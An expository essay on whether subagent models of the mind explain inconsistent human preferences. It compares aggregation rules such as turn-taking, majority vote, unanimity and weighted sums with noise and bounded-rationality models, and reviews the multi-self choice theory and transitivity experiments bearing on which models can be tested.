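# What subagent models of the mind predict about inconsistent human preferences

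## What subagent models say about preferences, and what they compete with

A subagent model treats one person's mind as a group of parts, each with its own goals or its own ranking of the options. Together, the parts produce the person's behavior. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave the idea its best-known modern form in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), and therapists, economists and philosophers have their own versions. Part of the idea's appeal is that it accounts for inconsistent preferences, since a group can reverse its decisions, as parliaments do. People choose one thing on Monday and the opposite on Tuesday, and they do things while believing they should do something else.

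Two other explanations don't divide the mind into subagents. The person may have a single ranking and sometimes make mistakes, or may have a single ranking but too little attention, memory or patience to apply it properly. Subagent models and both of these explanations predict inconsistency, so we can't tell them apart just by finding it, but we might by looking at its pattern.

### Coherent preferences and how they fail

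Preference coherence is the degree to which a person's preferences are complete, transitive, and unchanged by irrelevant options, wording, time or the person's temporary state. Economics relies mainly on the first two conditions. According to *Rationality*, a chapter of an online textbook on behavioural economics, the most basic analysis of consumer choice requires only those two.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. A woman with a job offer abroad and a sick father at home may be unable to rank going and staying. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred pounds a year in salary would settle the matter, but it doesn't, so her preferences are incomplete.

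Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A flat-hunter violates it if she prefers the first flat to the second for its light, the second to the third for its rent, and the third to the first for its short commute.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding or removing a third option does not change the choice between the other two. A shopper who would take the £20 toaster over the £40 one, but takes the £40 one when a £90 model stands beside it, violates the condition. But a diner might reasonably switch from the chicken to the fish on noticing that the menu also lists sea urchin, because a kitchen that can handle sea urchin can probably handle fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* give the usual reply, that such conditions cover only changes of menu that carry no information about the options, and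 then question whether anyone can identify those changes without relying on conditions of the same type.

The remaining failures are easier to recognise. Preferences can change with wording, as when a shopper buys mince labelled "90% lean" and leaves the packet marked "10% fat". They can also change with the person's state. The same shopper fills the trolley with crisps before lunch but would not have bought any after it. Preferences can change over time too. *Akrasia as a collective action problem* describes a woman named Maud who sets her alarm for six at bedtime, then repeatedly hits the snooze button in the morning.

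The fullest recent statement of the subagent view, a series of essays by Kaj Sotala, uses a different notion of coherence. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, calls the single agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction", meaning a simplification that works until the details underneath start to matter. One essay in the series, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, defines coherence roughly as switching to a better strategy for achieving your goals when you become aware of one. This definition concerns how people respond to a discovery, while the economist's conditions concern the pattern of their choices. A person can meet one standard and fail the other. Someone who does the chores in a wasteful order, but changes it as soon as a friend points this out, is coherent by Sotala's test. Someone who always picks the phone over an idle quarter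 of an hour, and always regrets it, may have a complete and transitive ranking and still fail that test.

### Parts that bid and parts that block

In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) compares each of Minsky's small agents to a subroutine in a computer program and warns against picturing them as a community of little people, because agents lack people's general-purpose abilities. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for saying that it is a process that pushes behaviour one way.

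*Conflict*, a section of Minsky's book, describes a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder makes a tower taller, and an agent called Wrecker knocks it down. Both serve a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which serves Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If Wrecker is ready to smash the tower before Builder has finished, their conflict weakens Play-with-Blocks against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict drags on, it also weakens Play, and Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky, who does not have the two agents vote or bargain, calls this the principle of noncompromise. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces its wording, in which the conflicting agents end up "dismissed". The principle implies that, of two equally hungry children, the one torn between building and smashing should leave to find food sooner, which one could test. But Minsky did not quantify an agent's strength,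 and Singh reports few attempts to implement much of the theory, partly because the book presents it in fragments.

Sotala's account comes closer to describing a mechanism. It uses a neuroscience model of the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Many brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids" for or against an action, and a strong bid suppresses its competitors until one action dominates. While a person is eating, the hunger system's bid suppresses the threat system's. If a predator appears, the threat system's bid surges and suppresses the hunger system's, and the person runs. Bids also carry more weight when the concern behind them matters more in the situation, so the process amounts to what Sotala calls "an implicit expected utility calculation".

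Some parts are strong enough to block the others. Sotala calls these protectors, a concept he takes from Internal Family Systems, Richard Schwartz's form of psychotherapy. Protectors form after a painful experience and act to prevent a repeat. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, but refusing still feels dangerous, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask. This only partly works, so a third produces exhaustion and low mood, which give him an acceptable excuse for not delivering. Each new protector deals with a problem the previous one caused, and together they keep him, clumsily, out of the trouble he fears.

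Sotala derives from this three conditions for people to change their behaviour. The mind as a whole must give a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better. No heavily weighted part that expects harm from the new behaviour may be blocking it. And the person must have enough slack in their life to evaluate anything new. Akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, is then disagreement among parts. Sotala argues that people who keep a bad habit don't know it is bad, because only some of their parts are convinced.

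Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without drawing on neuroscience. Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, argues that a person can rationally do what seems best from the standpoint of "part of me" even when that conflicts with what seems best from the more comprehensive standpoint of "me".

The account predicts that change will be hard when the benefit of the new behaviour is remote, when evidence for it comes from a source less trusted than direct experience, or when the old behaviour is occasionally very rewarding, as looking at a phone is. It also predicts relapse under stress, because stress shifts control from slow goal-directed systems to fast habitual ones. These predictions are sensible, but most of them also follow from a model of a single cautious learner who is unsure whether the new habit is better. The idea of protectors is more distinctive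 but harder to test. If a person fails to change, one can always suppose that a protector is responsible, and *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, an earlier essay in the series, adds that a mind built this way may have great difficulty noticing some of its protectors. Unless somebody measures a part's weight separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, the explanation cannot be shown to be wrong.

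Readers made much the same complaint about an older proposal, Alexander's *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (2010), which divided the mind into a conscious and an unconscious agent with different aims. One commenter compared the model to epicycles, the extra circles ancient astronomers added to save their model of the planets. Another, asked whether they never experienced akrasia, said that of course they did, but "all it says is that sometimes I'm conflicted." Alexander replied that no more elegant model dealt with mental conflict without skipping the difficult parts. That is a fair challenge to the critics, but it does not make akrasia evidence for two agents.

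### Two rivals with a single ranking

A noise model gives the person one stable ranking and adds random errors to its expression. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how groups of decision-makers combine their preferences, uses a common form of it:

U(x) = u(x) + ε

Here u(x) is the fixed value of option x and ε is a random error from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. If one applies an error of this kind to the difference between two options, the chance of choosing A over B is

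P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

When two options have equal value, a person is equally likely to choose either. A difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. So people should often choose the worse option when the values are close, and rarely when they are far apart. They still choose the better option in any pair more than half the time, so this kind of noise can never make their majority choices form a cycle. Statisticians call this property weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

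A bounded-rationality model also has one agent, but attributes its mistakes to limits on attention, memory or reasoning, and to the shortcuts people use to cope with those limits, rather than to random error. Much of the research on cognitive biases belongs here. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* says that anyone who pictures humans as goal-directed agents will naturally look to biases as the source of irrationality, and counts this as a mistake of earlier writing on the subject. Yet this model is closer to the subagent view than that criticism suggests. Sotala's short definition of "subagents" allows that they may be only different sets of beliefs, which one system consults one at a time. A critic could describe such a system as a single agent that has trouble retrieving its beliefs.

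### Three jobs and four rules

Minsky's *Prologue* lists "What happens when agents disagree?" among the questions a theory of the mind must answer. For preferences, everything turns on it. Suppose a woman is choosing among jobs A, B and C, and that three parts of her rank them differently:

- Ambition: A, then B, then C
- Comfort: B, then C, then A
- Curiosity: C, then A, then B

Each part is perfectly coherent. How coherent she is depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns three rankings into one choice.

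**Taking turns.** On each occasion one part, drawn at random with equal chances, decides alone. Offered A or B, she takes A whenever Ambition or Curiosity is in charge, which is two times in three. She also takes B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, so the noise model cannot produce them. Any transitive ranking satisfies at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because satisfying all three or none would be a cycle. The three choice rates must therefore sum to between 1 and 2, however often each part is in charge. This is the triangle inequality, and her rates sum to exactly 2. It holds for every mixture model, in which each choice follows one transitive ranking drawn from a probability distribution. Random turn-taking is a mixture model in which each ranking belongs to a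 part.

Subagents can also take turns by time period. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) treats a consumer who lives for n periods as a succession of selves, Self 1 to Self n, with conflicting interests. Self 1 cares more about consumption in period 1 than in period 5. For all the selves to agree, Self 5 would have to share that ranking, which would oddly mean caring more about consumption long past than about consumption today.

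Under **majority vote**, all three parts vote on each pair. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Her choices now form a cycle every time, and her three rates sum to 3, which no mixture of transitive rankings allows. If she compares two jobs and then compares the winner with the third, the third job wins. For example, she ends with C if she starts with A against B, and with A if she starts with B against C.

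Under a **unanimity** rule, she changes jobs only if no part objects. Comfort objects to swapping B for A, Curiosity to swapping C for B, and Ambition to swapping A for C. Two parts object to each reverse swap. As a group, the parts don't rank any job above another, so she keeps whichever job she has. Her preferences are incomplete but never circular. An observer would need to know her current job, and nothing else, to predict her choice. John Wentworth's committee model of the mind uses this rule.

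**Weighted sum.** Each part scores its first choice 2, its second 1 and its last 0, and the parts have weights of 0.5 for Ambition, 0.3 for Comfort and 0.2 for Curiosity. Then:

- A: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2
- B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1
- C: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7

She always ranks the jobs A, B, C. Nobody watching her choices could tell that she had parts. Adding a little random error to the totals gives exactly the noise model.

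This rule is special because of a theorem about societies that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if every individual and the social planner obey expected utility theory, and the planner respects the Pareto principle (roughly, never overruling a unanimous preference), then the planner must be adding up the individuals' utilities. The same reasoning applies if the individuals are parts of a mind and the planner is the whole person. If the parts and the person are all coherent about gambles, and the person never overrules all the parts at once, then the person's utility must be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities.

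The weighted sum gives consistent choices only while the weights and scores stay fixed. If a tiring month shifts a tenth of the weight from Ambition to Comfort, the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A falls to 1.0, B rises to 1.2, and she changes her mind about the best job although the jobs are the same. Sotala's bids behave like this because their weights depend on the situation. The scores can change too. If the parts award points afresh for each menu, then with only A and B on offer, each part gives 1 to the job it prefers and 0 to the other. Under the same new weights, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, but when C is added back, B wins by 1.2 to 1.0. An option she does not take has reversed her choice between the other two, purely because of how the parts award points.

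Sotala's essays use different rules for how parts compete. In the akrasia essay, the bids work like a weighted sum, with something close to a veto for protectors. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* uses a toy model in which parts vote for what enters consciousness, and at each step the system draws a winner with chances in proportion to the votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in place for several steps. If that means winning three independent draws in a row, an intention with 60% of the votes succeeds about 22% of the time and one with 40% about 6%, so a modest lead in votes becomes a large lead in action. A part with only 30% of the votes can still often block an intention, because it wins at least one of any three draws about two-thirds of the time. The two rules therefore make different predictions about how often a person wavers, even though the parts are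 much the same.

The choice of rule affects attitudes to risk as well as transitivity. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* combines the preferences of two cautious people in two ways. The pair becomes more risk-averse when both must approve, and more risk-seeking under polyarchy, where one approval is enough.

### What each model predicts

The rival single-agent models can be put to the same test. If A is best and C worst, the noise model predicts that she will mostly choose in that order, and that most of her mistakes will be between the jobs closest in value. The bounded-rationality model is harder to distinguish from a majority vote because it can produce the same choices. Suppose she has no parts and values each job by adding its scores for pay, hours and interest. A gets 8, 3 and 0, for a total of 11. B gets 0, 7 and 3, for 10. C gets 3, 0 and 6, for 9. Her true ranking is A, B,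 C. But adding takes effort, so she compares each pair only on the feature that differs most. Between A and B that is pay, and she picks A. Between B and C it is hours, and she picks B. Between C and A it is interest, and she picks C. This is the same cycle as the majority vote, with the same certainty, but it comes from a single set of values and a shortcut for comparing jobs.

Showing her the totals would distinguish the two explanations. She should drop the cycle if she was saving effort, but she has no reason to if her parts really do vote two to one.

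Saying that the mind has parts predicts nothing about whether preferences are coherent until the rule for combining the parts is specified. Depending on the rule, the same three parts have produced wavering, a fixed cycle of preferences, paralysis and fully consistent preferences. Counting the parts does not help either, because *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under one standard way of pooling probabilities, a single agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. Once the rule is fixed, the models' predictions differ in ways that an experiment could detect.

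| Rule or rival | The woman with three jobs | Failure of coherence to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns at random | A over B, B over C and C over A, each 2/3 of the time | Choices that vary between occasions; weak stochastic transitivity can fail | Three choice rates that sum to more than 2 or less than 1 |
| Majority vote | The same cycle every time | Stable cycles that survive reflection | One steady order where the parts' known rankings imply a cycle |
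| Unanimity | Keeps her present job | Unranked pairs; choice depends on the starting point | Regular moves to options that some part opposes |
| Weighted sum, fixed weights and scores | A, then B, then C | None | Any cycle, or any reversal with mood or menu |
| Noise model | Mostly A, then B, then C | Random slips, most often between close options | Majority choices that form a cycle |
| Bounded-rationality model | Depends on the shortcut; a cycle if she compares only the largest difference | Systematic errors that shrink with time, clear display or explanation | Inconsistency that persists when she fully understands it |

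## Can a model with several selves fit any pattern of choice?

In the example of the woman with three jobs, we knew from the start how each part of her ranked them. A real person's parts aren't known in advance, so modellers usually look at the person's choices first and then work out which parts could have produced them. Economists have found that this leaves so much freedom that a model with enough selves can usually fit any pattern of choices.

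### One ranking fewer than the options

A choice function specifies the single option a person would choose from every menu that can be formed from a set of options. Three options form four menus with at least two options (three pairs and the full set), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only six of these come from a single ranking, because three options can be ranked in six ways. The other 18 violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. With four options, there are 20,736 choice functions and only 24 rankings.

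In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) asked how many rankings it takes to explain a pattern of choice. Their model is a form of taking turns in which any ranking can determine the choice from any menu. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. Two rankings can therefore explain any of the 24 possible patterns on three options, and three can explain any of the 20,736 on four.

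The proof starts with an option, b, that the person does not choose from the full menu. Each of the other N − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person chooses an option other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If they choose b, the menu must be missing at least one option, because they don't choose b from the full menu. The ranking that puts a missing option first has b second, so b is the highest-ranked option on this menu.

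Kalai and colleagues take an example from a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa. A diner orders chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. Suppose that she would take either of the other dishes over frog's legs. Let b be chicken. The recipe then gives two rankings:

- steak, chicken, frog's legs
- frog's legs, chicken, steak

The first ranking explains every choice except her taking chicken over steak, which the second explains. According to this model, she orders chicken because the self in charge wants frog's legs most and chicken second, and frog's legs aren't on the menu. This fits her choices perfectly, but nobody would believe it. A more natural pair of rankings has her prefer chicken in ordinary restaurants and steak in ones that serve frog's legs, because frog's legs suggest a good kitchen, just as sea urchin on a menu can suggest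 that the fish is good. Kalai and colleagues concede that much of this second pair's appeal is that it is easy to say when each ranking applies, which counting the rankings doesn't capture.

The share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 rankings approaches zero as the number of options, N, grows, and the bound in the proof puts it below 1 in 600 for 20 options. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose the number of rankings as a measure of how much an explanation is worth. Nineteen rankings can fit any pattern of choice among 20 options, but two can fit almost none, so finding two that account for all of someone's choices is a real discovery.

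The number of selves needed depends on the rule for combining them. If a voter always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale of 100 candidates, explaining those choices by selves that take turns requires more than 40 selves, each with its own ranking. Kalai and colleagues remark that two opposed considerations, which the voter balances on every menu, may explain the behaviour better. A model whose selves bargain, like the one in de Clippel and Eliaz's *Reason-based choice*, could therefore need far fewer selves.

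### A fixed rule is not enough

Adding a frog's-legs self looks like cheating because the modeller decides after the event which self made the choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, remove that freedom by assuming that the modeller knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine into a decision. They show that even then there are "typically no testable implications" unless the modeller also limits the number of selves.

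In their models, each self has a utility function, which gives every option a score. A fixed formula, called an aggregator, combines the scores into a choice. The formula may take account of what else is on the menu, as it did when the parts of the woman with three jobs awarded their points afresh for each menu. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), the working paper behind the article, says that economists, psychologists and marketing researchers had already proposed models of this kind. It requires only that the formula have some simple properties. The dependence on the menu is essential, because a weighted sum with fixed weights and scores cannot produce even one cycle.

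Ambrus and Rozen measure how irrational someone is by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The diner has one, because she chooses steak from the menu of three but not from the menu of two. They show that the number of violations a model is guaranteed to accommodate rises linearly with the number of selves. If the formula is also scale-invariant (roughly, if measuring utility in different units would not change the choice), then, except in knife-edge cases, the model needs at most five selves, each with its own utility function, per violation. Someone with ten violations would need at most about fifty selves. A finite set of options allows only a finite number of violations, so a model with enough selves can always explain every choice.

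Majority voting illustrates how a model with a fixed rule can fit so many patterns of choice. To make the parts choose A over B without affecting any other comparison, a modeller can add two parts. One ranks A first, B second and the remaining options below in some order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in reverse order, and then A and B. Both put A above B, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. By adding two parts for each pair, the modeller can reproduce any set of pairwise choices without changing the rule.

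The five-to-one bound guarantees that a given number of selves can fit a certain number of violations, but it doesn't limit how many more they can fit. A model with fifty selves can fit ten violations and may fit many more. So the bound can show that a model is empty, meaning that it fits every pattern of choice, but it can't show that a model with only a few selves rules anything out. To show that, one has to find a pattern of choice that the model can't fit.

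### Models that choices can refute

Manzini and Mariotti (2007) found such patterns for a model in which two criteria always apply in the same order. The first removes any option that it ranks below another on the menu, and the second picks from what remains. In an earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005), they describe an arbitrator who must choose among three allocations, a, b and c. Compared with a, allocation c makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the arbitrator discards a whenever c is available. Otherwise fairness decides, and a is fairer than b, which is fairer than c. The arbitrator therefore chooses in a cycle, taking a over b, b over c, and c over a, even though both criteria are sensible.

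Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function can come from a shortlist of this kind if and only if it meets two conditions. The first, called Expansion, is that an option someone chooses from each of two menus is also the one they choose from the combined menu. The second, which later authors call Weak WARP, is a weakened form of the weak axiom of revealed preference, the economist's usual test of consistency. Suppose a customer chooses steak over fish when those are the only options, and still chooses steak when the menu adds a long list of pizzas. Under Weak WARP, the customer must not switch to fish when the menu adds only some of those pizzas, because if the full list gave no reason to prefer fish, part of it can't either.

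The diner fails the Expansion test. She chooses chicken over steak and chicken over frog's legs, so she should choose chicken from all three, but she orders steak. No shortlist can explain this. Neither rival can remove chicken at the first stage, because chicken wins both pairs. Chicken either removes each rival at the first stage or beats it at the second. Manzini and Mariotti point out that the same reasoning holds for any number of criteria. A strict enough rule can therefore be tested even without a limit on the number of parts, and Ambrus and Rozen's "typically" presumably allows for such cases.

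*Rationalization* (Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni, 2013) offers a different theory, which easily explains the diner's choices. In its example, Dee prefers a movie to work and work to visiting a relative in hospital, but she will only do what she can justify to herself. She can tell herself one of two stories. In the first, work is urgent and comes first. In the second, work can wait, so the hospital comes first, then the movie, then work. When she can choose only between work and the movie, the second story justifies the movie. When she can also visit the hospital, the movie comes first in neither story, so she stays at work. The diner's switch from chicken to steak has the same form.

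This theory can fit any pattern of choice among three options, so an experiment with only three could never refute it, but one with four could. The basic version fits a person's choices exactly when they satisfy Weak WARP. If Dee's preferences must also form a proper ranking, her choices must meet a stronger condition, No Binary Chain Cycles, which rules out cycles in the preferences inferred from her reversals.

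Suppose Dee chooses the movie over work, switches to work when the hospital visit is added, and switches back to the movie when she could also go to the gym. If some story puts the movie first among four activities, it also puts it first among three. She could therefore have justified the movie when there were three, but she chose work, so she must prefer work. By the same reasoning, she could have justified work when there were only two, but she chose the movie, so she must prefer the movie. These conclusions contradict each other, so the theory rules out this pattern. A model in which two selves take turns without restriction can fit it, because one self can put the movie first, the other can put work first, and the modeller can choose which self decides from each menu.

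Neither of the refutable models needs subagents, which is awkward for anyone who believes in them. Manzini and Mariotti present shortlisting as a shortcut used by a boundedly rational person, and Dee has one stable ranking. Single-agent models with changing moods can be refuted too. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, model a drinker who gains 1 from alcohol and loses 2 from being drunk. The drinker treats sobriety as something that drinking won't affect, and so drinks and ends up at −1, when abstaining would have given 0. Their model covers moods, temptation and self-image, but it rules out cycles in pairwise choice.

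Choices alone may not even reveal which theory explains them. Cherepanov and colleagues observe that their theory has the same formal structure as a theory of limited attention, in which people choose the best of the options they happen to consider. They separate the two with an anecdote about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two on sale and bought neither, though he would have bought either if it had been the only one. Schelling told the story himself, so he presumably noticed both encyclopedias and knew he could leave without one. His account therefore rules out the attention theory, which his purchases alone could not do, and leaves open the possibility that he couldn't justify picking one encyclopedia over the other.

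### The unconvinced part

Informal talk of subagents is less constrained than any of these models, because it usually comes with no fixed rule and no limit on the number of parts. If a smoker quits, enough parts were convinced. If she doesn't, some of them "remain unconvinced", in the words of *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. If she quits for a month and starts again, a part has changed its mind or a new one has spoken up. Eric, the man who could not say no, has three protectors for three awkward habits. That is one protector per mistake, well within Ambrus and Rozen's allowance of five. The account might be true of Eric, but it would have fitted him just as well if he had been rude, sociable and full of energy.

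In an online discussion of Sotala's essays, one defender of Internal Family Systems said that examples contradicting the model would be valuable, but admitted not being able to think what they would look like.

PJ Eby, who works with clients on changing their behaviour, goes further and calls agency "an unnecessary hypothesis". Internal Family Systems has three main kinds of part: exiles, which hold painful memories; managers, which try to keep the pain from arising; and firefighters, which try to stop it at any cost once it has. Eby describes what all three do without using parts. In Eby's account, some experiences are so painful that people never want to repeat them. They may keep such an experience out of mind through denial, distraction or a resolution to be so perfect that nobody will ever reject them. Whatever succeeds in this brings relief, and the relief reinforces it.

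Sotala answered that this would not predict a mind that dreads losing social standing and also keeps reinforcing behaviour that loses it. Eby replied that it would, since reinforcement doesn't have to be consistent across situations. A drink brings relief now and disgrace later, and the relief is what reinforces the drinking. Eby seems to be right on this point. Every theory of addiction has to explain the effect of rewards that come sooner than the harms, and explaining it doesn't require two agents.

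Eby is less convincing in arguing that parts are superfluous because therapies that never mention them also work. A therapy can change something without naming it, so this only counts against someone who claims that a therapist must address the parts as parts, and Sotala had not claimed that.

This dispute reflects an old worry about explaining the mind with homunculi, or little people. If we explain a person's wants and decisions by saying that smaller beings inside want and decide things, we still have to explain wanting and deciding, now for each of those beings. Eby's version is that "dividing people into lots of mini-people isn't a reduction". Calling the parts things that try to achieve something doesn't help either, because we then have to explain what trying consists of.

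Sotala replied that an agent can be very simple. The definition Sotala favours requires only values, a model of the world and some way of searching for actions, and any of these can be so rudimentary that a thermostat qualifies. A manager part that watches for threats and acts when it detects one can also be described as a stored record of sensations that once came before something bad, along with a response that the brain triggers when they recur. Sotala sees the second description as an explanation of how the first one works. Sotala also agreed that the language of parts can mislead, and said that a rewritten essay on Internal Family Systems would put things differently. Eby took this as conceding the argument.

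The reply answers the homunculus objection, because a mechanism as simple as a thermostat has no wants to explain. But it means giving up the claim that parts are anything more than learned rules. It also doesn't make the theory easier to refute, because a modeller can add a new rule for each choice the theory doesn't fit as freely as a new part.

Eby's alternative differs from Internal Family Systems in a testable way. Eby holds that the brain has a few standing mechanisms, comparable to muscles, for things like signalling distress or punishing wrongdoers, and that people learn only when to use them and on whom. On this view, a mechanism for criticism can't take on a different function, whereas in Internal Family Systems a part that has spent years criticising its owner can be persuaded to become an adviser.

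Other defenders of subagents say that they are describing behaviour and take no view on the mechanism that produces it. Economists treat utility functions the same way. This position is reasonable, and it means that a good fit is no evidence that the brain is divided into parts. But it doesn't answer Ambrus and Rozen, because their result is about descriptions of behaviour, and a description that fits every possible pattern of choice doesn't describe any particular person.

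### What a testable version needs

Sotala thinks it is useful to describe a mind as having parts when the parts affect one another, as members of a parliament do. One example is a robot that can make cookies, poke its finger at a hot stove or daydream. One part, Cook, votes for cookies, and another, Masochist, votes for the stove. A third, Safety, only wants to avoid the stove, so at first it votes at random for cookies or daydreaming. Because Cook is already voting for cookies, Safety gradually learns that doing the same keeps the finger off the stove more reliably, and so forms an alliance with Cook.

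Whether the alliance works depends on the rule that turns the parts' votes, one each, into a choice. If the option with the most votes wins, the alliance succeeds completely, because the stove loses two to one, whereas a three-way split would have given it one chance in three. If the system instead draws a single winner at random, with chances in proportion to the votes, the stove has one chance in three whatever Safety does, so Safety has nothing to learn. If the robot acts on the first option to win three such draws in a row, the alliance cuts the stove's chances from 33% to about 15%. The story sounds equally plausible under all three rules, so a testable model must first state which one it uses.

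The model also needs a limit on the number of parts, and that limit must be low relative to the number of options. There are eight possible patterns of pairwise choice among three jobs, and a majority vote among three parts can produce all of them. It produces the six consistent orders if the parts agree, and the two cycles if they disagree in the way that Ambition, Comfort and Curiosity did. A similar limit applies to estimating how often each part is in charge. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, study hidden types of chooser, which may be different people or different states of one person, when an observer sees only how often each option on a single menu gets chosen. They show that the observer can recover the share of each type only if every type can be paired with a different option that it might choose, which is impossible if there are more types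 than options.

The last requirement is a measure of the parts that does not come from the choices they are supposed to explain. Kalai and colleagues accept the economist Amartya Sen's point that one cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them. Identifying the parts behind the choices also takes outside evidence. For the woman with three jobs, a researcher might ask her beforehand to rank the jobs separately on prospects, hours and interest. If those rankings match the ones that Ambition, Comfort and Curiosity were given, and the rule is majority vote, the model allows only one of the eight patterns, which a person guessing at random would hit one time in eight.

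## Repeated choices between gambles: several rankings taking turns, or one ranking with errors?

Of the four aggregation rules, taking turns is the easiest to test, because the test needs only one person who makes the same choices many times. A person with one ranking should mostly follow it, with occasional errors, while a person whose parts take turns should move between several rankings. Psychologists have collected data of this kind since the 1950s, often with gambles. Most of them were testing whether preferences are transitive, but their results also bear on whether parts take turns.

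### Tversky's five gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky tried to elicit cyclic choices using five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so e offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. On average, e was worth about 37 cents more than a.

Each gamble's card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the prize were easier to see than small differences in the chance. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, taking a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the difference in chance between a and e is too big to ignore, so they would choose e over a, completing a cycle.

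Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who already showed this tendency. In each of five weekly sessions, they chose four times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, for a total of 20 choices per pair. He mixed in pairs of other gambles to stop them remembering their answers. The first student took a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but took e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violations were significant in his tests for five.

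Tversky explains these choices by a shortcut the students used to compare gambles. This is a bounded-rationality model, and it doesn't need to divide the mind into parts. One student described the shortcut afterwards, saying he went by the prize when the chances were close and otherwise by the chances. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with these gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, as one would expect if people ignore only small steps.

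Tversky, however, compared his results with the standard chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities and the data fall outside them. Iverson and Falmagne redid the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one of the violations remained significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

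### An adviser and three classrooms

Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that even a real violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. In their example, Jim, a doctoral student, meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). He offers each pair 30 times, and she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A 20 times each. Jim doubts her rationality and thinks of moving to Bob's adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%.

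When Jim confronts her, she explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has been teaching. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, so her ranking is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she is next to the library, and it is B, C, A. On Fridays she is near the coffee shop, and it is C, A, B. Ambition, Comfort and Curiosity had the same three rankings in the three-jobs example. Each ranking is transitive, but together they lead her to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A at a rate of 2/3 each.

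This is a mixture model, so the triangle inequality applies. As with the jobs, every ranking satisfies either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If q is the combined probability of the rankings that satisfy two, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q

Because q is a probability, the sum must lie between 1 and 2. Jim's adviser uses only rankings that satisfy two of the statements, so her q is 1 and her rates sum to 2. Bob's adviser takes C over A 30% of the time, so his rates sum to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and q would have to be 1.1, which is impossible. We can also see the problem without using q. If he is closer to A than to B on 90% of occasions, and closer to B than to C on 90%, both are true on at least 80%, and on all of those he is closer to A than to C. So he should take A over C at least 80% of the time, wherever he teaches,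 but he does so only 70% of the time.

Five gambles form ten triples, each with an upper and a lower limit, which makes 20 inequalities. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), explains that for up to five options these inequalities are the only constraints the mixture model places on choice rates. Anyone whose choice rates satisfy them could have been switching between transitive rankings.

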